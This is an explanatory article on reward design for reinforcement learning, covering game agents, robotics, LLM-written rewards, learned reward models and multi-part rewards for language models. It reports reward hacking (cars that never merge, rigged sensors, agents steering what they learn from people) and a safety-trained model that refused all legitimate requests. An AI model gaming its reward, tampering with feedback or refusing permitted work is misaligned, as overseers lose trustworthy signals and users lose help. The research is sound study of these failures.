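The designers subtracted 0.6 points for killing an enemy hero because a kill also brings a great deal of gold and experience, which would otherwise make the total reward too large. The penalty looks like a mistake unless it is read alongside the other weights. The reward for health follows a curve, so a hero loses about 0.56 points with the first half of its health and 1.44 with the second.

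At these weights, 1,000 units of gold earn 6 points, more than the 5 points for winning. An agent might therefore collect gold and never finish the game. The design discourages this by subtracting the enemies' average reward from each hero's own, so two teams that only collect gold, at the same rate, both earn nothing. All rewards except the one for winning also shrink by 40 percent every ten minutes, because heroes grow stronger and would otherwise earn most of their points late in the game. After half an hour, the same gold is worth 1.3 points.

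Another setting, team spirit, controls how much heroes share their individual rewards. The designers ultimately wanted full sharing, but early in training a hero learned more easily when it was rewarded only for its own actions.

Berner and colleagues modelled these rewards loosely on potential-based shaping, but acknowledge that its guarantee does not apply here. *Gym-μRTS* (2021), which describes a small strategy game for research, uses a similar reward and notes that in both games an agent may earn more from other rewarded behaviour than from winning. In Gym-μRTS, a win earns 10 points and each combat unit earns 4, so producing three units earns more than winning. The designers chose these weights by hand with very little tuning. They did not make the reward for winning much larger because, anecdotally, large rewards can make learning worse. They tracked wins separately.

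OpenAI Five might not have needed most of its reward components to learn the game. In a smaller experiment, Berner and colleagues trained an agent on wins and losses alone. To their surprise, it reached a skill rating of 155, compared with about 100 for a scripted program and 254 for the version that beat the champions. It learned much more slowly than an agent with the full reward and played the opening less well. For this game, then, the extra components mainly made learning faster, though nobody knows how good an agent trained on the simpler reward would have become after ten months.

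OpenAI Five also had help outside its reward. The match used 17 of the game's 117 heroes, and hand-written scripts bought items and controlled the courier. When OpenAI opened the system to the public, it won 99.4 percent of 7,257 games, counting those its opponents abandoned, and lost 42.

### Fast laps and good manners

Gran Turismo Sophy, Sony AI's agent for the racing game Gran Turismo Sport, needed a reward for something harder to score. Racing drivers have to be fast, but they must also avoid unfair contact with other cars, and human judges called stewards decide what is unfair. Wurman, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning*, describe a weighted sum of eight components, which they tuned by hand:

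- progress, in metres along the centre line of the track
- a penalty for leaving the track
- a penalty for touching a wall
- a penalty for sliding tyres
- a bonus for gaining ground on nearby opponents, with an equal loss for falling back
- a penalty for any collision
- an extra penalty for running into the car in front
- an extra penalty for unsporting collisions

Several of these components close gaps left by the others. For example, measuring progress along the centre line rewards cutting corners, a loophole that Sony AI's *Training the World's Fastest Gran Turismo Racer* also mentions. When the agent leaves the track, it therefore earns no progress points and receives a penalty that grows with the square of its speed. At one very fast circuit, Wurman and colleagues had to stop squaring the speed because the numbers became too large, and they doubled the penalty at two difficult sets of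 bends.

The off-track penalty also helped the agent drive faster. Without it, the average lap on one track took 115.07 seconds instead of 114.47, and the share of laps within the track limits fell from 98 to 90 percent. With a fixed penalty for every time step, presumably in place of the progress reward, the agent took more than 130 seconds per lap. It evidently learned much less from this penalty, even though the penalty adds up to the lap time and so measures it more directly.

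When rewarded only for progress, the agent learned to follow a fast opponent instead of racing it, collecting points for distance without risking a collision. The passing bonus gave it an incentive to overtake.

Racing etiquette was the hardest thing to put into numbers. The game records when cars touch but not who is to blame. Wurman and colleagues tried to assign blame by rules, but as the rules became more accurate, stewards and test drivers judged the resulting agents much too aggressive. They eventually penalised every collision, whoever caused it, and added extra penalties for those that were probably unacceptable. This is a cruder measure of fault, but it produced better behaviour, perhaps because an agent that is penalised for every collision gains nothing by finding gaps in the rules about blame.

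In July 2021, four copies of Sophy lost a team event to four of the world's best drivers by 86 points to 70. Wurman and colleagues then enlarged the network, improved the training and the mix of opponents, and made small changes to the reward. In October the agents won 104 to 52, although they received two penalties for excessive contact on the last track. Sophy received the positions and speeds of other cars directly from the game, a condition that later work has relaxed. *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing* (2025) reports champion-level racing in Gran Turismo 7 by an agent that relies on vision.

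### Why games are easier than robots

Both teams could let their agents fail many times because failures in a game did no physical damage. According to OpenAI, OpenAI Five played 180 years of games against itself every day. Sophy drove more than 45,000 hours in solo practice on one track. Each game also had a final result that the designers had not made up, so they could check whether a rising reward meant better play. Sportsmanship had no such result, so Sony's team relied on people to watch the races and object to unsporting driving.

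A home robot has few of these advantages. Its designers can use a simulator, but a simulated flat may not contain the owner's vase, and tidiness has no official score.

Even in simulation, hand-written rewards for humanoid robots still fail on long tasks. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which a humanoid has to walk to a package, stand behind it, make contact and push it gently to a target while keeping its balance. The reward has to cover every stage, and too much weight on any one destabilises the behaviour. For example, a reward mainly for getting the package to the target may lead the robot to throw it. With the reward human designers wrote for this task, the robot reached the package but did not deliver it.

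Lee and colleagues tested four whole-body tasks of this kind, and the human-written rewards largely failed. On 12 shorter tabletop tasks, such as picking up objects and inserting plugs, the human-written rewards also did substantially worse than rewards written by software. But the comparison favours the software, because it revised its rewards over five rounds using the same learning method later used to test them, while the human-written rewards came ready-made with the benchmarks. The Hungry-Thirsty experiments showed that a reward may do badly simply because the learner has changed.

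### When the agent improves

A reward that seemed to work with one agent can also fail with a more capable one. Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt studied this in 2022 by giving agents flawed rewards and keeping a separate true reward for comparison. They varied the agents' capability by changing model size, how finely the agents could control their actions, the amount of noise in their observations, and training time. The more capable agents often earned more of the flawed reward and less of the true one.

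Sometimes the true reward dropped suddenly as models got larger. In one simulation, a car had to merge onto a busy road. The flawed reward was the average speed of all the cars, and the true one depended on how long their journeys took. Smaller models merged, but larger ones stopped the car before it joined the road, because merging slowed everyone else down. Suppose nine cars are on the road and merging brings all ten down to 80 kilometres per hour. If the tenth car stays stopped, the others can do 100 and the average rises to 90, even though the tenth car never completes its journey.

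A designer who had tested only the smaller models would have found nothing wrong with average speed as a reward, and would have seen no trend pointing to the change. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt therefore proposed monitoring policies for anomalies, and offered some initial detectors. They found sudden drops in only some cases, and their simulations do not show where such a drop would occur in another system. In Çağatan and Zhao's boat race, too, only the two largest models learned to exploit the reward.

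### Is an almost correct reward safe?

Designers would benefit from being able to prove that a flawed reward is harmless. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, a 2022 paper by Joar Skalse and colleagues, defines a proxy reward as hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the expected return under the proxy while lowering it under the true reward. Designers would have to prove that the proxy is unhackable, meaning that no such switch exists.

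The main theorem is that if the agent can choose from all policies, including those that act partly at random, an unhackable proxy must rank every policy exactly as the true reward does. The only exceptions are trivial cases where one of the two rewards gives every policy the same return.

Suppose a cleaning robot gains one point for each piece of dirt it picks up and should lose 20 points for each object it breaks, but the designers set the penalty at 19. The robot can then change its habits so that, on average, it picks up 19.5 more pieces of dirt for every extra object it breaks. Each extra breakage then raises the written reward by half a point while lowering the true reward by the same amount. A robot that can mix careful and careless routines in any proportion can usually find such a trade, and a smaller error in the penalty only narrows the range of such trades.

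Skalse and colleagues show that simplifying a reward by leaving out details often leaves it hackable, even when the simplification seems natural. They conclude that a proxy reward has to meet demanding standards before it is safe to optimise. They suggest using rewards learned from people as aids to training an agent, not as full specifications of what it should do.

The theorem shows that a harmful switch exists, but not that training will find it or that the switch will do much damage. With a weight of 19 instead of 20, the robot loses at most one point per broken object on any switch that raises the written reward. Average speed on the busy road was a far worse proxy, because it could rise while a car stood still forever.

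The result also depends on which policies are available. Suppose the robot has only three routines, which pick up 50, 60 and 70 pieces of dirt and break an average of 0, 0.1 and 2 objects. The true reward gives them 50, 58 and 30 points, and the written one gives them 50, 58.1 and 32. Both rank the routines in the same order, so the error does no harm. But if an update adds a fourth routine that picks up 79.3 pieces and breaks an average of 1.1 objects, the robot will switch to it because it scores 58.4 under the written reward, even though its true score of 57.3 is lower than the second routine's 58.

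## Can software or human feedback take over part of the designer's work?

In a study by Booth and colleagues, experts each tried about four reward functions in an hour. A language model can write dozens in minutes, and a fast simulator can train an agent on each. Some other methods have the agent treat the designer's reward as a clue to what the designer wanted, and others learn the reward from people's judgements. All of these methods still need people to specify at some point what counts as success.

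### Letting a language model write the code

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, had OpenAI's GPT-4 write reward functions for simulated robots. Their system, also called Eureka, works in a loop:

1. GPT-4 receives a description of the task and the simulator's source code, without any existing reward.
2. It writes 16 reward functions, each of which also reports the value of every component.
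3. The system trains an agent on each function that runs, and scores the agents with a separate success measure.
4. It picks the function whose agent scored highest and summarises how each component and the success score changed during training.
5. GPT-4 uses the summary to write 16 new versions of that function, and the loop repeats.

Eureka could try up to 400 reward functions for one task, over five searches of five rounds each. The summary includes the reward components because a success score alone doesn't show which one is at fault. Leaving them out lowered the average score across nine tasks by 28.6 percent.

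Generated code can contain mistakes that are easy to overlook. In one published example, a robot hand has to turn an object to a given position, and the reward includes a penalty for spinning it too fast. The penalty starts at a speed of 0.5, where it is almost 0.2 points, but the formula reduces it as the speed rises. At a speed of 1.5 the penalty is only about 0.001 points, so it barely discourages fast spinning.

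Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 tasks and report that it outperformed expert-written rewards on 83 percent of them. That figure seems to include ties, since they also say that Eureka matched or beat the experts on all nine tasks in one benchmark and 15 of 20 in another, for a total of 24 of 29. Eureka had an advantage because it chose among many candidate rewards using the same measure that decided the comparison, but the training settings had been tuned to suit the human-written rewards.

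On several tasks, Ma and colleagues also started Eureka's loop from the human-written reward, and the resulting reward beat both the human-written one and the one Eureka wrote without it. They suggest that designers usually know which facts about a task matter but are less skilled at turning them into a reward. Participant 25 in the Hungry-Thirsty study made this kind of mistake.

### Who supplies the success measure?

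The benchmarks supplied Eureka's success measures. For the 20 tasks in the larger benchmark, each measure was a program that checked whether the robot had succeeded. Eureka automates much of the work of turning a sparse reward into one an agent can learn from, but designers still have to define what the agent should achieve. To use it for a cleaning robot, they would first need a program that checks whether a flat is clean. If that program classified the flat as clean whenever the robot's camera was covered, Eureka would favour rewards that taught the robot to cover its camera.

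Ma and colleagues acknowledge that a success measure may not match what people want, or may not exist. In one experiment, a person gave GPT-4 written comments on how a simulated humanoid ran, in place of the automatic summary. Twenty other people compared videos of the humanoid trained with these comments and the one trained on Eureka's best automatic reward. A large majority preferred the one trained with human comments, although it ran a little slower.

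Lee and colleagues built software, the Reward Design Agent, that reviews the robot's behavior in the designer's place. GPT-5 splits a written instruction into subtasks and writes a reward component for each. After training, it scores each subtask from 0 to 1 based on recordings of the robot, explains the scores, and revises the subtasks and the reward.

In the package task, an early version of the humanoid leaned its torso against the box to push it. The benchmark counted this as full success, but GPT-5 noted that the hands were barely touching the box. Its revised reward multiplied the points for moving the box by the amount of contact from the hand touching it less. If either hand is off the box, the product is zero, so the robot can't make up for missing contact by pushing the box further, as it could with a weighted sum.

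Lee and colleagues measured both success and alignment, meaning how closely the robot followed the instruction, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Source of the reward | Tabletop tasks: alignment | Tabletop tasks: success | Whole-body tasks: alignment | Whole-body tasks: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human designers | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Eureka, using GPT-5 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.47 | slightly above 0.42 |
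| Reward Design Agent | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.42 |

Watching the robot made little difference on the tabletop tasks. On the whole-body tasks, it made the robot follow instructions much more closely but not succeed more often. Another OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, gave the alignment ratings based on five videos of each trained robot. The two models may miss the same things in a video, such as how hard a robot is pushing.

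A language model that judges videos sees only how the robot's behavior looks, so a robot could in principle pass by appearing to do the task without doing it. The risk is smaller here than if the robot trained directly on GPT-5's scores, because GPT-5 only chooses among at most 40 candidates in each whole-body search. But each candidate needs a full training run. On two test tasks, going from one candidate per round to eight raised success from 0.20 to 1.0. The method also struggled when subtasks conflicted. In a basketball task, the reward for catching the ball discouraged the robot from trying to throw it.

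### Comparing rewards during training

Designers can compare rewards with less computation by trying each one in a short training run. *RHYVE* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) pauses training, makes identical copies of the agent and trains each copy with a different reward. It then compares the copies on a common success measure, which the designers still have to supply.

Which reward does best in a comparison depends on how much the agent has already learned. A robot arm that can't yet reach a cabinet never gets into the situations where a good reward for opening it would help. Wu and colleagues found that early comparisons on such a task were unstable or favoured a reward for basic progress, while later ones consistently favoured a different reward.

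They therefore tested a schedule that started with the reward for basic progress and switched to one closer to the real task. Averaged over eight runs, its peak success score was 0.389 and its final score was 0.163, compared with 0.215 and 0.022 for using the second reward throughout. The short trials take extra computing time. When the runs using only the second reward got the same amount of extra training, their peak score rose to 0.339, but their final score stayed low, at 0.019. Results varied a lot between runs, so the difference in peaks is weaker evidence than the difference in final scores.

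The same schedule raised the peak from 0.211 to 0.639 with one set of rewards written by language models, but only from 0.145 to 0.207 with another. Every method did well at balancing a ball and failed at stacking cubes, so neither task could be used to tell which reward was better.

### A different reward for each question

Language models answer many kinds of question, and no single test of success suits them all. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RLAR*, trained models on mathematics, programming, translation and conversation together, and had GPT-5 choose a scoring tool for each question. If nothing in its library was suitable, GPT-5 could write a program, such as one that compares the final number with a reference answer or runs submitted code on test cases. It could also search the website Hugging Face for a reward model (a neural network trained to score answers) and download it.

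The table shows average scores across the tests.

| Reward used in training | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 37.8 | 29.1 |
| Rules chosen by people for each type of task | 33.6 | 44.4 |
| GPT-5 scoring every answer | 39.9 | 45.9 |
| RLAR | 41.7 | 47.2 |

RLAR also used about a fifth of the GPT-5 tokens (pieces of text) and a quarter of the computing time needed to have GPT-5 score every answer. But GPT-5 graded the conversation tests and half of each translation score, which may have favoured the two methods that relied on it. With Qwen3-8B, the human-chosen rule scored slightly higher than RLAR on school arithmetic, 95.3 to 93.7. Grading that task takes little more than checking the final number, so a more elaborate reward had little to add.

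The success measure now depends on reference answers, test cases, downloaded models and GPT-5's choice among them. GPT-5 also wrote some of the missing reference solutions. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the system generally treats developers' descriptions of their reward models as accurate, so a misleading description could cause it to make a mistake.

### Checking a reward before training

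Some of these systems run checks before training starts. The Reward Design Agent makes sure its code compiles, and RLAR tests whether its scoring programs run and whether its description of a downloaded model matches the documentation. This catches broken code, but a spin penalty that wrongly shrinks as an object spins faster would pass these checks. A designer could find that mistake by calculating the penalty at three or four speeds.

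Designers can also check a reward against complete runs. In 2025 Calarina Muslimani and colleagues proposed a metric that compares a person's ranking of example runs with a reward function's ranking of the same runs. Suppose a designer has separate recordings of a humanoid pushing a package with both hands, leaning on it and throwing it. If the throw has the highest return, the designer can tell that the reward needs fixing without training a robot. Knox and colleagues' comparison of a crashed car with a parked one works in the same way.

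Such a check covers only the runs somebody thought to include. Before OpenAI trained its boat-racing agent, few people would have thought to include a boat circling a lagoon. Lee and colleagues suggest having a language model look for faults in its own rewards before training. This might produce stranger examples, but they leave it to future work.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

Designers can't test a reward in situations they haven't imagined, but an agent can be cautious when it meets one. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat the written reward as evidence about the true one. They assume that the designer chose a reward that works well in the training environment. The agent considers many possible true rewards and asks how likely the designer would have been to write this reward if each of them were the true one:

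P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × V)

Here V is the true return of the behaviour that the written reward produces in training, and β is higher the more skilled the designer is assumed to be. Bayes' rule then turns these likelihoods into a probability for each possible true reward.

In one example, a designer named Alice builds a robot that should reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. Her training maps contain dirt, grass and targets, and she doesn't consider that the robot might encounter lava. Her reward therefore gives no useful guidance on lava, and a robot that follows it literally may drive into the lava.

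Suppose the robot loses 1 point for each step. A short route takes four steps and crosses one square of lava, while a detour takes eight steps and avoids it. The robot considers three possible weights for lava: −10, 0 and 10. The training maps had no lava, so all three weights would have produced the same behaviour there, and the robot has no reason from training to prefer one. Under these weights, the short route scores −14, −4 or 6, and the detour always scores −8.

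The short route still has a better average score than the detour, −4 against −8, so uncertainty alone does not keep the robot out of the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot choose the plan with the best worst case. The short route's worst score is −14, which is lower than the detour's, so the robot takes the detour.

The same reasoning can protect a robot from a misleading sensor. In another test, two sensors always agreed during training, but later one read some lava squares as a target while the other read them as grass. Alice could have meant either sensor's reading, so the robot went to a target that both sensors recognised. A cleaning robot with a camera and a separate dust sensor could use this to avoid counting a view of a white wall as success.

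In simple maps, robots using this method reliably avoided the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues then made the task harder by describing each square with 50 numbers, none of which directly indicated lava. The robot still did about as well when Alice's reward used those numbers directly. It did much worse when a program first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target, because the program could label lava as a target, leaving the robot no reason to be cautious.

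The method also makes the robot avoid good surprises, such as an unfamiliar pot of gold, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that asking the designer questions will be important. The method also requires that the robot consider the true reward, or something close to it, among the possibilities, and that the designer's reward work in training. The second requirement is a big assumption, since many experts in the Hungry-Thirsty study submitted faulty rewards.

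### Learning a reward from people's choices

People who can't write down what they want can often say which of two results they prefer. To train a reward model on such choices, developers adjust it to give the preferred answer a higher score. In the usual method, if one answer scores d points more than another, the model treats the probability that a person would prefer it as

1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ)

A two-point lead thus means an 88 percent chance. Once trained, the reward model can score millions of answers that nobody has looked at.

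Training against a reward model can push an agent towards answers that score well for the wrong reasons, which researchers call over-optimisation. Feng and colleagues tested three published reward models by training Qwen3-8B with each. All three raised its score on harder mathematics problems, from 19.8 to between 35.8 and 72.6, but its score on school arithmetic fell from 32.0 to zero. The two tests required different formats for the final answer, and Qwen3-8B had learned to use the harder test's format for both. It may still have been able to do the arithmetic, but the reward models had not enforced an explicit formatting instruction.

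One of the three was a reward model that Feng and colleagues chose for its strength in several languages. Training on it slightly improved Qwen3-8B's translations but ruined those of Llama-3.1-8B, whose score for overlap with reference translations fell from 21 to zero. Like a hand-written reward, a reward model that works for one learner may fail badly with another.

People can correct a reward model by judging new answers as the agent improves. But if the agent keeps learning what people want while it acts, it may be able to influence what they tell it.

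### Learning a goal from the reward signal

*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) proposed an agent that uses its reward signal as evidence about a hidden goal. The agent starts with a list of possible goals, each with a probability, and updates the probabilities when it receives a reward. The designers don't have to know the exact goal in advance, and the agent is supposed to pursue the goal instead of the signal.

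Without a further rule, this agent behaves like an ordinary reinforcement learner. Suppose it thinks its goal is to win at chess with probability two-thirds and to lose with probability one-third. A lost game is worth −1 under the first goal and 1 under the second. The agent can lose on purpose and rig its reward sensor to always read 1. Only the second goal gives a reward of 1 for a lost game, so after seeing that reward the agent would be certain that it was supposed to lose. It therefore expects the plan to earn 1 point.

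Everitt and Hutter prevent this by having the agent make two predictions about the reward before it acts. One comes from what it expects the sensor to show, and the other from its current beliefs about the goal. If it fixes the sensor, the first prediction gives a 100 percent chance of a reward of 1, but the second gives only a one-third chance. The agent may take an action only if the two predictions agree, so it can't use this plan. Losing with a working sensor is worth

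2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3

which is less than the 0 points for the neutral position, so the agent doesn't lose on purpose.

They also tested the idea in a toy model with 20 states, some of which had a faulty sensor. An ordinary reinforcement learner always chose a state where the sensor showed the maximum reward. Under most settings, the new rule restricted the other agent to states with a working sensor.

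The proof and the experiment cover an agent that takes a single action. The designers have to provide a suitable list of possible goals and make sure the two predictions agree whenever the sensor works. In the toy model, identifying two states with a working sensor was enough, but it isn't known how well this would work with a realistic list of goals. The possible goals are also defined on states of the world, so a cleaning robot would still need a way to represent a clean floor.

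### Steering the lesson

An agent can also influence what it learns without tampering with a sensor. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike et al., 2020) gives the example of a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts whichever goal the parent names. Being a banker earns 10 points and being a doctor earns 1. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", it will ask the mother. The child then learns nothing about which career is right, because its choice of parent determined the answer.

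The child will even accept a lower score under both goals to get the easier one. Suppose visiting the mother takes away 2 points and asking the father takes away none. After the visit, a banker would end up with 8 points instead of 10, and a doctor with −1 instead of 1. The child still visits the mother, because 8 points as a banker are better than 1 as a doctor.

Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process riggable if the agent's actions can change which goal it should expect to learn. Preventing this is not enough. In another example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and its goal is to win with that colour. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two goals, so that it earns points when its opponent wins. Each goal still has a 50 percent chance, so the process isn't riggable. The agent swaps them anyway, because losing on purpose is much easier than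 winning.

Their stricter condition is that the goal must depend only on facts about the environment that the agent can't influence. If both parents are certain to agree, the child can ask either of them and will learn what they already think. Armstrong and colleagues also describe a way to make any learning process meet this condition by using counterfactuals. For example, the child could adopt the answer it would have received under a fixed rule, such as always asking the father. It would then gain nothing by visiting the mother, but somebody would have to choose the rule, and the child would have to work out correctly what the father would have said.

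## What happens when rewards of several parts train language models?

A language model writes its answer one token at a time and usually receives a single reward when the answer is finished. Developers want the answer to be correct, polite, reasonably short and in a format that other software can read. No single measurement covers all of these qualities, so developers add several together to produce the reward.

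Yang and colleagues sort these measurements by where the judgement comes from: a reward model trained on preferences, a rule that a program can check, or another language model acting as a judge. A typical mixture includes some of the following:

- a correctness check, such as whether the final number matches the known answer, or what share of its tests a program passes
- a format check, such as whether the reasoning and the answer appear between the right markers
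- a length term, such as one point for staying under 4,000 tokens
- a preference score from a reward model
- grades from a rubric

Much of a multi-part reward is hard-wired, since developers write the checks and usually fix the criteria and weights before training. But neural networks produce the preference scores and rubric grades, and a model in training can learn to fool those networks, as Yudkowsky expected an AI to fool Hibbard's smile recogniser.

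### OpenAI's rule-based rewards

A chatbot should refuse to help with a crime, but it should help a programmer who asks how to kill a Python process. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) documents how OpenAI researchers tried to teach a model the difference.

Human ratings had caused problems. Some raters favoured answers that gave people at risk of self-harm the number of a US hotline, which is useless in other countries. The first model trained on the safety ratings refused every legitimate request in the test set, so it got a perfect safety score. Only a third of the legitimate requests in the data had an example of a bad refusal, so the reward model scored refusing almost as highly as helping. The safety ratings made up only 1 percent of the reward model's data. To make the ratings a fair comparison, the researchers replaced one of the less-than-ideal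 answers to every legitimate request with a bad refusal.

Their alternative breaks the desired behaviour into short statements, called propositions, such as "the response contains a short apology" or "the response criticises the user's request". A grader, which is another language model, estimates the probability that each proposition is true of an answer. The total reward is

total = preference score + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₙφₙ

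where each φ is one of these probabilities, or the probability that the answer belongs to a class such as "ideal". There are between 18 and 23 of them, depending on whether the model should comply, refuse firmly or refuse with sympathy.

Mu and colleagues fitted the weights to a ranking. For a criminal request, a polite refusal ranks above a judgmental one, which ranks above an answer with forbidden content. They had a model write four answers of known rank for each of about 6,700 prompts, then adjusted the weights so that, as far as possible, each better answer outscored each worse one by at least 1 point. If the preference score is 2 for a judgmental refusal and 1.5 for a polite one, the rules have to give the polite refusal at least 1.5 points more to reach that margin. The fitting takes a couple of minutes on a laptop. People labelled only 518 answers, which the researchers used to improve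 the grader's instructions.

Members of the research team compared the resulting models without knowing which was which.

| Reward | Answers without disallowed content | Legitimate requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| With human safety ratings | 100% | 84.7% |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% |

On a separate set of unsafe prompts from real conversations, the three models avoided disallowed content 69.3, 99.8 and 96.0 percent of the time, according to an automatic grader. The third model, trained with the rules, was slightly less safe than the second but made far fewer needless refusals.

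The result depended on the weights and the grader. When Mu and colleagues set the weights by hand, from 1 for an ideal answer down to −1 for disallowed content, the models generally refused legitimate requests more often. The smallest grader judged 44 percent of propositions correctly, and the largest judged 94 percent correctly. Mu and colleagues acknowledge that the method suits behaviour that can be broken into easily judged statements, and that rules for a good essay would be harder to write.

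### A marking scheme for every question

Rubrics extend the same approach to questions that don't share a common set of rules. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) gives each prompt its own list of weighted criteria. Training on a single correctness check is the special case in which the rubric has one criterion with a weight of 1.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses a common form of the score:

R = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₖsₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

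Each s is 1 if the judge finds that the answer meets the criterion, and 0 otherwise. Suppose someone asks whether they can take ibuprofen with their blood-pressure tablets. The rubric might give 5 points for warning that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure, 3 for suggesting they talk to a pharmacist and 2 for asking which tablets they take. An answer that does only the first two scores 8 out of 10, or 0.8.

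The judge also needs instructions. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), it receives one criterion, a scale on which a higher number means either more of a good trait or more of a bad one, and worked examples with the correct grades. It must quote or paraphrase the evidence for its decision and return a whole number.

### Points for tidy code

A mixture can raise the total reward without improving the thing developers care about most. Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Execution*, studied this with two programming models, DiffuCoder and Dream-Coder. Both are diffusion language models, which start from a masked text and fill it in over many passes instead of writing from left to right. The researchers used five components, each worth between 0 and 1:

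- format: whether a program can find any code in the answer
- syntax: whether the code follows the grammar of the programming language
- static checking: a score from Pylint, a tool that looks for likely mistakes and poor style without running the code
- similarity: how closely the code matches a reference solution in wording and structure
- tests: the share of test cases that the code passes

Only the tests measure whether the code works. They provide sparse rewards on hard problems, so the other components are meant to provide more frequent ones.

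The total reward rose with each component that Ouyang and colleagues added. Most of the increase came from the easier components. The format and syntax rewards soon approached their maximum, while the test reward stayed low and erratic. Ouyang and colleagues call this reward dominance. The table shows the percentage of problems that each model solved on LiveCodeBench, the hardest of three benchmarks. A problem counted as solved only if three separate attempts all passed every test.

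| Reward in training | DiffuCoder | Dream-Coder |
|---|---|---|
| Tests only | 14.9 | 3.6 |
| Tests, format | 8.9 | 8.7 |
| Tests, format, syntax | 10.7 | 9.3 |
| Tests, format, syntax, similarity | 8.4 | 9.3 |
| Tests, format, syntax, static checking | 10.8 | 3.9 |
| All five | 9.9 | 11.1 |

DiffuCoder scored lower with every mixture than with tests alone, while Dream-Coder scored higher, though in one case by only 0.3 points. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that extra components interfere when the tests already provide a useful signal, and help when they provide almost none. All runs used the same random seed, so some of the differences may be due to chance. For example, it is hard to explain why static checking would cut Dream-Coder's score from 9.3 to 3.9 when the full mixture, which also includes it, has the best score of all.

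DiffuCoder scored highest on LiveCodeBench, at 15.5 percent, when its only reward was static checking, even though that reward is imperfect. On the easier HumanEval benchmark, it scored 67.1 percent with static checking alone, compared with 53.9 percent with tests alone and 54.1 percent with the best mixture.

A high total reward does no harm in itself, because these training methods compare several answers to the same prompt, and a point that every answer earns cancels out. The format reward therefore affects training only while some answers earn it and others don't. Similarity scores nearly always differ between answers, so they can keep moving the model towards the reference solution's wording long after the format reward has stopped affecting training.

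### Two criteria for the price of one

Comparing answers can introduce its own fault. In a widely used method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model writes a group of answers to each prompt. The training program subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, a measure of their spread. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training makes that answer more or less likely.

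Suppose there are two answers and two criteria, each worth one point. If one answer meets neither criterion and the other meets one, the totals are 0 and 1. The average is 0.5 and the standard deviation about 0.707, so the advantages are

(0 − 0.5) / 0.707 = −0.707 and (1 − 0.5) / 0.707 = 0.707

If the better answer meets both criteria, the totals are 0 and 2. The average is 1 and the standard deviation about 1.414, so the advantages are again −0.707 and 0.707. Meeting two criteria therefore counts no more than meeting one, as Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out in *GDPO*.

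Without the division, the two cases would get different advantages, ±0.5 and ±1. Liu and colleagues, mostly at the chip company NVIDIA, tried leaving it out on a task where a model must call outside tools in a set format. The model's choice of tools improved about as much as with GRPO, but none of its test answers had the right format.

Their method, GDPO, normalises each reward separately and then adds the results. If one of two answers wins on both criteria, it gets 0.707 for each, or 1.414 in total. If it wins on one and ties on the other, it gets 0.707, because the tie adds nothing. GDPO then normalises the sums across the whole batch of prompts, which keeps them from growing as developers add rewards.

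GDPO does not recover every lost distinction. In an example from Liu and colleagues, three answers earn one point each, the first two on one criterion and the third on the other. The normalised rewards are 0.58, 0.58 and −1.15 for the first criterion and −0.58, −0.58 and 1.15 for the second, so with equal weights they cancel exactly, although the paper says that GDPO, unlike GRPO, would produce a signal here. GDPO also changes what a weight means. The weight multiplies an answer's standing within its group, so it no longer fixes how many raw points on one criterion are worth a point on another.

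In the tool task, a model with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 32.8 percent accuracy with GDPO and 30.2 percent with GRPO over five runs. It used the right format 80.7 percent of the time with GDPO and 76.3 percent with GRPO. The gains from GDPO were smaller for a model twice the size. Liu and colleagues also trained three models on mathematics, with one point for a correct answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens. The table shows the models' results, in percent, on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition.

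| Model | Correct: before | GRPO | GDPO | Too long: before | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8 | 23.1 | 29.4 | 91.5 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4 | 50.2 | 53.1 | 85.6 | 2.1 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7 | 54.6 | 56.9 | 71.3 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

GDPO did better than GRPO on both measures, but with either method the models got fewer answers right than before training. On easier benchmarks the two methods were closer, and GRPO was sometimes slightly more accurate. Other researchers soon adopted GDPO. *APE* (2026) uses it to train a model that rewrites prompts for image generators, and *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) uses it to train a search agent.

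### Why a smaller weight may not help

The mathematics models lost accuracy because it is much easier to write a short response than a correct one. In the smallest model's run, the length reward reached its maximum within about 100 training steps, while the correctness reward fell.

Liu and colleagues tried the change a designer would think of first, which is to lower the weight on length. With DeepSeek-R1-7B, cutting the weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how many answers were too long, and only a weight of 0.25 made a clear difference.

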